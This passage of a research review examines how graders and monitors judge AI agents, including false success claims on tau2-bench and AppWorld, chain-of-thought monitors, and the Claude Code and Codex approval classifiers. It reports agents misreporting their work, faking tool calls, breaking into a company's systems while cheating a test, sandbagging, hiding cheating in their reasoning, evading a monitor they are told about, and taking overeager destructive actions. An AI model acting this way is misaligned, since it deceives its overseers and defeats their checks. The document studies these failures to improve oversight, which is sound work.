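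In the opposite failure, overjustification, the agent does worse work to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, an agent that the evaluator wrongly rates as optimal must show at least one of the two failures when compared with a truly optimal agent that the evaluator would rate lower.

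The second example shows why more scepticism isn't always better. The agent has to install NumPy, a mathematics library, and the normal log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. When the evaluator was 90% sure that showing nothing meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation. When the evaluator was only 10% sure, the agent installed NumPy but produced a long log that the user didn't want.

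One remedy is for the training algorithm to account for what the evaluator can't see and how the evaluator interprets silence. This correction led to the right action in three of four small simulations where ordinary training chose the wrong one, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the training feedback can't show that the evaluator would value the two runs differently.

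#### Evidence from trained models

Lang and colleagues' theory assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so it doesn't cover agents that describe their own results. Smyth and colleagues gather some evidence about such agents, including an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Smyth and colleagues also report that OpenAI traced false claims its o3 model made about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

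OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested were released after that change, but still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training caused this. They suggest that graders may have rewarded convincing reports, or that the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always finished the work when they said they had. In that case, even a grader that could see everything would have had no false claims to penalise.

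Showing graders an agent's steps can also give the agent a reason to falsify them. Smyth and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The calls and results shown to Mohammadi's grader were reliable because the test program had recorded them and the agent could not edit them.

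## Removing the agent's words: customer-service agents and reasoning monitors

If a planner's account of its own work can mislead a grader, an operator could delete that account and leave only the record of actions. On the simulated support desk, that record was enough for a grader that Mohammadi had told to check each step. But those runs were scripted, and each had one planted fault. Advani deleted the words of real customer-service agents, and the graders did little better than chance with or without those words.

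### Claims that the database contradicts

Advani calls a failed run a false success if the agent claims to have completed the task and the state of the system contradicts that claim. The term applies regardless of how a grader judges the run.

In the first dataset, eight models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public benchmark. A program compared each run's final system state with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani then sorted the failures by their closing messages, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as honest failures. A manual check of 200 runs agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of cases.

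False successes made up 45% of the airline's failures and 47% of the shop's, but only 3% of the telecom company's. The telecom customers could check the system's state themselves, which may have discouraged false claims, but one such business is too few to establish the cause. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The second set has 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of these runs. Advani excluded agent designs that always write "success" from this figure.

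### Five graders and three views

To test graders on tau2-bench, Advani took about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Five models read each run and judged whether the agent had completed the task. AUROC measures how well each grader separated the two groups, and 0.5 is chance.

| Grader | Full record | Closing message removed | All agent language removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
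| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.545 |

Removing the closing message slightly improved the scores of four of the five graders. With about 200 runs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the differences between columns may well be due to chance. The evidence that all the scores are low is much stronger.

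Different instructions didn't help much either. Advani told the graders to go through the run turn by turn, to verify a checklist, or to remember that agents sometimes claim work they haven't done, and no version scored above 0.65. Three graders received the benchmark's own task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with it, and the other two scored 0.53.

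That result is surprising because a grader with the list only had to look for each action in the record. The clinical graders tested by Fox and colleagues had similar trouble noticing what was absent. Some evidence may also have been missing, because Advani cut tool results to 300 characters when preparing runs for a separate detector, and the graders may have read the same shortened text.

### What the graders took as success

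Advani's explanation is that graders treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, failure scores from three of the graders were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with such language than for runs in which the agent admitted failure.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the words caused the difference, because agents that give up also act differently from agents that claim success. The graders rated honest failures worse than false successes in all three views, including the one without any agent language, so something in the tool calls must have given a similar impression.

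A smaller test changed only the agent's closing message. GPT-4o rewrote the messages from 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure so that they claimed success, and the tool calls stayed the same. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%), so the false message misled them in some cases but not in most.

On AppWorld, the graders saw only a sequence of calls such as `GET /amazon/cart`, with no results and no prose. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this is little evidence of whether graders can spot a failure. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures, so all 200 runs had failed. A perfect grader would have rejected every run and scored an AUROC of about 0.5.

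Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, well below 0.5, so it usually rated the agents that falsely claimed success as closer to completion than those that admitted failure. Advani attributes this to graders taking a high volume of activity as a sign of progress. That explanation fits the hard tasks, where false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34, but not the easy tasks, where false successes averaged 23 and honest failures 37.

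### A trained detector

Advani's much simpler detector did better. It counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, gives rarer ones more weight, and learns from labelled runs which of them accompany a false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in its training data. A version that counted calls instead of words reached 0.95 on AppWorld, but it too only separated false claims of success from admitted failures, so an operator can't use it to determine whether a run succeeded.

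The tau2-bench score is also easier to reach than it looks, because a detector that recognised only the type of business would score about 0.71. Nearly all the false successes came from the airline and the shop, while 44% of the successful runs came from the telecom company. Still, on the sample that the graders judged, which Advani balanced across businesses, the detector scored 0.83 and the best grader scored 0.64.

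Advani also reports that when each method flags a tenth of the runs, the detector catches 72% of false successes and the best grader catches 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's runs but nearly half of the grader's. Even a perfect grader that flagged a tenth of its runs could have caught only about a fifth of the false successes.

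The detector works less well on a business it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. A simple linear version recovered to 0.83 when given 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business. The detector also relies on wording that a planner could change, and the confident rewrites evaded it in 10 of 50 cases.

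The classifier in *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses only actions and results. It compares a new run with about 33 labelled runs of the same task, and on tau2-bench it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95. The agents' reasoning added no useful information, so Gill and colleagues left it out. The record of actions and results therefore contains good evidence of the outcome, at least for a grader that has examples of the same task succeeding and failing, which Advani's graders did not have.

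### Monitors that read private reasoning

A database can show whether a refund went through, but not why an agent acted as it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The wrong answers look like honest mistakes, but a grader may find evidence of intent in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers.

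Guan and colleagues (2025) built tests to measure how much this reasoning reveals, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since used them. In these tests, one model does a task, and a grader answers a question about what the model did.

| Kind of test | What the model does | What the grader has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Answers a question to which the researchers have added a hint | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
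| Process | Solves a problem that has only a few valid solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Does a task on which a program can measure some property, such as cheating on a coding test | Whether the output has that property |

The grader sees the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. In its simplest form, the score is

g-mean² = share of positive cases flagged × share of negative cases passed

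A grader that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25 on average.

Guan and colleagues found that graders did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally more revealing. OpenAI found the same pattern in its tests of Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that reasoning can help, but the tests favor graders that can read it, because the first two kinds of question are about how a model reached its answer, which the answer alone often doesn't show.

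OpenAI's sabotage test had the opposite result. Astra worked on a real coding task while also carrying out a second task that it had been told to hide, such as disabling a monitoring system. Graders that could see the actions did much better than those that saw only the reasoning, and Astra almost never evaded a strict grader that saw both. Unlike a wrong answer on a test, disabling a monitor is incriminating in itself.

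OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's reasoning, tool calls and results together in actual use. Anthropic's grader for Claude Code doesn't receive any of the agent's prose.

### Reasoning as working memory

The case for reading this reasoning depends on the model needing it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token, information moves only from earlier layers of the model to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Long calculations must therefore pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory.

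A planner can leave a fact out of its closing report without affecting the work, which is already done, but a model that leaves a necessary step out of its reasoning may be unable to finish the task. OpenAI tested this by asking models to solve difficult maths problems in secret while writing software, and to hide the answers in the code. Astra solved the problems, but a grader that saw everything and was checking for unrelated maths always detected it.

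In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the reasoning behind five models' correct answers to hard questions. It scored legibility (whether a person could follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contained every step needed to reach the answer). The models' average scores ranged from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage. But the tests gave the models no incentive to hide their reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues advise developers to test separately for deliberate evasion.

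Some newer designs do more of their work outside the text. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a model that drafts a whole block of text at once and refines it repeatedly, passing lists of numbers from one draft to the next. Its longest chain of calculation without a readable step at first appeared to be 28.6 times as long as that of Gemma 4, a comparable ordinary model. But the numbers could be reduced to a few likely words at each position without harming performance, and if those words count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. In tests adapted from those of Guan and colleagues, graders learned about as much from this model's text as from Gemma 4's.

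Ordinary models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how long a person needs to solve the competition maths problems that a model fails half the time when it must answer immediately. OpenAI reports the institute's estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model's written reasoning may show no trace of a task that the model can do without it.

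### When training rewards clean-looking reasoning

A developer might want to penalise a model whenever a grader finds cheating in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) put such a grader into the training reward. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises their result as showing that this can produce obfuscated cheating, in which the model still cheats but its reasoning no longer reveals it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) concludes that the penalty leads models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

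Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test and loses 1 point if the grader finds cheating in its reasoning. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Works honestly | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes innocent reasoning | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work gets more reward than open cheating, but hidden cheating gets the most. If the model ever hides its cheating by chance, training will reinforce that behavior.

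When a grader finds no cheating, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may only have stopped writing about it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* found both outcomes in training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The grader's reading was equally low whether the model rarely cheated or cheated almost all the time.

Greater accuracy before training doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared real graders with artificial ones, which gave the correct verdict except for errors inserted at random. Artificial graders that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real graders of equal or higher initial accuracy, probably because a model can learn which cheats a real grader tends to miss but can't predict random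 errors. This explanation matches Christiano's condition for informed oversight, that the weaker agent can't foresee where the overseer's estimate will be wrong.

#### Rewards that never touch the reasoning

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that depended only on the output and favoured the wrong behaviour. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two equally good responses and was rewarded for favouring the one from a Gemini model. The third task rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others.

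The models learned to give the wrong output in 59% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, yet their reasoning was mostly about the instructions in the prompt. Models planned how to stay within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much. A grader that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the bad runs. When asked to identify which models had trained on the wrong reward, it scored an average of 0.17, below the 0.25 of a coin toss. A program that counts words would have caught every violation of the limit.

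Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy in which another model looked at runs with high and low rewards, guessed what the reward favoured, and added this description to the training prompts. The trained model then stated the wrong goal openly in its reasoning, in phrases such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the two measures of monitorability rose by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points. Where possible, it would be better for an operator with an accurate description of the flaw to correct the reward itself.

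#### Reasoning that persuades the grader

Reasoning can also make a grader worse. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small Llama model to favour one kind of answer, such as taking a reward immediately, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The model increasingly ignored the principles and argued that its answers satisfied them. In one case, it reasoned that a racist essay would help society by making people angry enough to fight racism.

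A grader of the same size first saw only the principles and the answer, and then the reasoning as well. Once it saw the reasoning, the grader passed some answers it had correctly rejected, and this happened more often as training went on. The reasoning misled a stronger grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, far less often, on at most 2 of 60 answers.

No reward was designed to produce persuasive reasoning. But in the main experiment, the prompt told the model to state its preferred answer and then go through the principles one by one, which encourages it to justify a choice it has already made. The questions were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning, so the model could use the text to argue for its answer.

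### A model that knows about its reader

Astra can change its reasoning on request much more easily than OpenAI's earlier models could. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. Davies and Bearman report no such jump at other companies. Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning. In one example, when OpenAI asked Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

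OpenAI then tested whether Astra would use this ability on its own. The researchers told it to break into a planted target, and a grader that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack. In another version, they also told Astra that such a grader was watching, but did not ask it to evade the grader. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the grader caught substantially fewer attacks. Some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A grader that also saw the actions still caught all of them.

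Mentioning a grader did not by itself have this effect in the sandbagging test, where Astra had to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. But when the researchers told Astra to avoid detection, the grader that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which sees everything, including the actions, caught almost none from either model. Seeing the actions therefore did not make up for the lack of a grader that looked specifically for sandbagging.

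Astra's reasoning is also less revealing than Sol's in ordinary conditions, mainly because it is shorter and sometimes empty. Much of the gap disappears when the two models' reasoning is equally long. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward clean-looking reasoning to any significant extent, and is still investigating why Astra controls its reasoning so well.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish how well graders do when they see only an agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report such comparisons, and Anthropic compares results with and without reasoning on one test of covert sabotage. The companies use different tasks and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

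### Text written for a grader and text written to do the work

These results support treating a planner's text differently depending on its purpose. A planner writes closing reports, plan summaries and justifications for a reader, and it can make them more favourable without changing how it does the task. Reasoning that a model needs to solve a problem is harder to fake, because changing it may spoil the solution.

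Knowing that a passage comes from a private channel isn't enough to tell the two apart. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it replies, but Advani found that in its false successes the model reasoned that the action should have worked without checking whether it had. A more useful test is whether the planner needed the text for the task and whether it had reason to expect a reward for how the text looked. Even necessary reasoning loses some of its value once the planner learns to write it for a grader.

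An operator could use this difference by having the grader judge twice, first from the actions and results alone and then with the reasoning included. The second pass could add a flag, for instance if the planner had written that it was cheating, but it could not remove a flag from the first pass, even if the planner gave a good excuse. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, this rule would have kept every correct rejection that the reasoning later overturned.

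The rule would increase false rejections, since each run would have to pass twice. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's honest coding runs already looked suspicious to OpenAI's grader because the reasoning mentioned temporary hacks that the model later undid. The operator would also have to keep the second verdict out of the planner's training reward, or the planner could learn to stop writing the admissions the second pass checks for.

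## Two approval systems for coding agents: Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review

Anthropic and OpenAI each make a coding agent whose commands a second model, the grader, can approve before they run. Both companies keep the agent's private reasoning from the grader. Anthropic's Claude Code also removes the messages the agent writes to its user and the results its commands return, while OpenAI's Codex leaves many of them in.

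Anthropic introduced its system, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Both replace a person who would otherwise click "approve" at each risky step. OpenAI thought constant approval requests made users less safe (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Some users approved commands they didn't understand, and others turned the restrictions off or wrote standing permissions that covered any Python program. Anthropic found similar habits, with a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions starting in a mode that skips the prompts.

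### Which actions reach the grader

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit code in the project folder without review by the grader, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The user can inspect and undo those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, unless the user has written a rule that allows or blocks them. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

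Codex starts from a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can edit files in a set folder and run local commands but has no network access. The grader, which OpenAI calls a reviewer, acts only when the agent asks to do something outside those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which agents took 9,280 inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. In four of those seven, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three interrupted a user.

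When either system refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach or ask the user, so it can keep working. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. Auto-review stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A false rejection therefore usually leads to just one retry, which makes a strict grader more tolerable.

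### What each grader reads

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees a compact transcript followed by the exact request. The request can include a justification written by the agent. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a March 2026 change to Codex's code, stopped the program from repeating this justification when the agent retries a command, but left it in the request.

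| In the view? | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's explanation of the command | No | Yes, as of March 2026 |
| Commands and other tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| Results of those calls | No | The relevant ones |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No |

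Codex's reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, but it rarely does. Claude Code's classifier receives the project's standing instructions, which are in a file called CLAUDE.md.

When the planner proposes to free disk space by deleting the weekly backups, both graders would receive the user's request for space and the command `rm -rf /srv/backup/weekly`. Codex's reviewer might also receive the planner's remark about "bulky weekly backup sets" and an earlier listing with the folder's size. If the planner had searched for another copy of the backups, the result could also reach Codex's reviewer, but not Claude Code's classifier. The classifier would still have good reason to block the command, because Anthropic's default rules block the irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session, and the user never mentioned backups.

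OpenAI warns the reviewer about the risk of misleading text. The reviewer's instructions in Codex's public source code have told it to treat the transcript, tool results and proposed action as untrusted evidence and to ignore any instructions inside them. A similar warning only partly protected the graders of web agents.

A fuller view must also fit within a size limit. An early version of Codex dropped the whole transcript if the history of user messages was long enough, and so lost the recent tool result that explained the request. OpenAI changed Codex to keep a shortened transcript instead.

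#### Changes since the launch

Both products have changed since their makers first described them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while in August only those on some plans did. Automated runs and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, which replaced Sonnet 4.6.

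Anthropic's servers have also begun to review actions as part of the requests that run the agent. Anthropic's description of what the classifier receives covers the separate requests that Claude Code sends, so the server-side review may receive different information.

In April, Auto-review's reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues reported that month that stronger models were better at both spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August.

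### Anthropic's comparison of views

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, trying to help but going further than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake about what a command affects, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes, since it had examples of both from its own staff's sessions.

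In one such case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, the user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

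An overeager agent may believe its own justification. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". A grader that reads this may accept the agent's view of what the user wanted, which the grader is supposed to check. Removing the sentence from the grader's input also loses little evidence, because an overeager agent has no hostile plan that its messages could reveal.

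Another reason Anthropic removes tool results from the classifier's input is that they can contain planted instructions. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. If a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't see that instruction, but it can still block the agent's command to send them because the user didn't ask for it.

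Anthropic compared three views:

| View | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| User's messages and commands | The version it released |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Worse performance on overeager actions |
| Commands alone | Fewest false acceptances, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |

This is direct evidence from a working product that a grader can do worse with more to read. But Anthropic published no figures for the comparison, and its test set held only 52 overeager actions, so each one counts for about two percentage points. Anthropic also describes adding the messages and the results together, so we can't tell whether one of them caused most of the decline. It suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its actions. Only the second explanation depends on who wrote the text. A test that added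 neutral text of the same length would have helped separate the two explanations.

Tool results helped the graders in Ghafouri's clinical experiment, but those graders were checking whether an agent had done its work correctly. Claude Code's classifier mostly checks whether the user authorised an action, and the best evidence for that is what the user wrote.

#### The user's words as a source of error

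In most of the false acceptances that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded from the user's messages that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the existing history. The version that was given only commands couldn't make this mistake, which is probably why it had the fewest false acceptances.

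Anthropic tried to solve the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but each attempt did more harm than good. Under its current rules for consent, a user's message can clear most blocks only if it directly describes the exact action, so "force-push this branch" permits a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Such an approval normally covers one action. Consent can't override some rules, including the default ban on sending sensitive data outside.

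A user can also forbid an action in the conversation. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the review has happened. The classifier finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation at each check. Anthropic therefore warns that a restriction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

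When the planner delegates work to a subagent, the planner's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's session. The classifier would normally treat that text as the user's, so every task would look authorised. Anthropic has the classifier check the instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user asked for. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work, and Claude Code puts a warning above the subagent's report if the classifier finds a problem.

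### Where did the job number come from?

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to cancel a job, and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode's classifier can't tell which, because it doesn't see tool results such as the list. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted instructions. Codex's reviewer could look for the ID in the transcript, provided the shortened version still includes the list.

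The same gap keeps the classifier from checking whether code is public. An agent can look up a repository's visibility with one command, but Claude Code withholds the output from the classifier. Anthropic has the classifier treat a repository as private unless its name and host suggest otherwise or the user says it is public.

In some cases the agent can put the missing fact into the command. Deletion commands often contain only the name of a variable that stores the folder's path. If the classifier can't see the path, it blocks the deletion. Anthropic lets the agent try again with the full path written out, so the classifier can judge it. Writing out a job number doesn't help in the same way, because the number doesn't show whose job it is.

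#### Facts supplied by a program

Anthropic has also put selected facts back into the classifier's view without restoring the agent's own account of them. Claude Code looks up the repository's state for the classifier before a command such as `git reset --hard`. An organisation can describe its trusted servers and storage, or attach a small program that adds a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. In each case a third party supplies the information about the environment, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

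A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, suggests that such facts help. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public and whether it held unsaved changes. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Apollo had kept secret. Anthropic reports that, among the secret attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

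This result is compatible with the earlier comparison, in which adding text made the classifier worse. The earlier additions were long and came partly from the agent, while the new ones were a few facts chosen because they affected the decision. Anthropic also gave the classifier new rules about handling data, so the extra facts may not account for the whole improvement.

### Error rates on different tests

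Each company has published results for its own product:

| Grader | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | 0.4% false rejections |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% false acceptances |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% false acceptances |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
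| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% caught |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% caught |

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. It flagged about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions (8.5%). The second stage reasons about only the flagged actions, and it cut the number of flags to about 40. Because it can only remove flags, it also let through more of the dangerous actions. False acceptances rose from 6.6% to 17% on the overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic ones.

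The 17% is 9 of 52 actions. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice it. Anthropic drew the examples from actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so the set omits overeager actions that nobody noticed.

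OpenAI's 90.3% means the reviewer passed 9.7% of the synthetic overeager actions. This is lower than 17%, but it doesn't show that Codex's fuller view works better, because invented cases may be more obvious than real ones and the two companies used different models and rules. Trębacz and colleagues also give no sample sizes for their tests.

The false rejection rates are also hard to compare. Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests it received but only 0.07% of all actions, because the agent took most actions inside the sandbox, where they did not need review. Anthropic's 0.4% lies between the two, so either product can look better depending on which actions are counted. Some of the 0.9% may also have been correct refusals, because OpenAI counted a request as acceptable if a user had approved it, and users sometimes approve commands without understanding them.

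Some other figures depend on how OpenAI sorted its test cases. The 99.3% for prompt injection covers attacks that run hostile code, steal passwords or upload files. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the reviewer caught 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most missed cases were not serious enough to block and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be right, but it relies on the product's developers to judge which misses counted.

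Neither company presents its grader as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found cases where the grader approved something it should have refused, and Anthropic still recommends that a person review important changes to live systems. Both companies treat monitors of the agent's reasoning as a complement to the grader.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how many dangerous commands a person would have stopped. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. They then gave the same commands to the classifier.

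| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Because the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, using both would have stopped hardly any more than the classifier alone.

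These testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they were not working on their own code and knew they were in a test, though not what it measured. A careful engineer on a live system might do much better. The study also measured only dangerous commands, but Anthropic's separate figure of 0.4% false rejections makes it unlikely that the classifier did well just by blocking nearly everything.

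Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Users see a plan before the work starts, and they may find it easier to understand than a shell command. But rejecting a plan in Claude Code means asking the agent to keep planning, and users may do that because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the difference doesn't show that people are better at finding danger in plans.

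When the user approves a plan, Claude Code offers to carry it out in auto mode. The user bases this approval on the planner's description of the work. If the work runs in auto mode, the classifier then judges the commands without reading the planner's messages.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model rated how harmful the action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. For example, people may prefer manual approval when they work on systems where mistakes do more damage.

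### Tests that include both products or an outside team

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run the same prompt-injection attacks against both products. The test ran 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, on the versions that were public on 17 July 2026.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, no approval step | 0.09% on average |
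| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no approval step | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so this test is weak evidence of how much the classifier added, although Anthropic presents it as evidence for auto mode. Auto-review made a much larger measurable difference, reducing successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds. Even so, more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review than against the Claude models with no approval step, so the choice of agent mattered more here than the choice of grader.

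Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, and Anthropic notes that this version could change the results.

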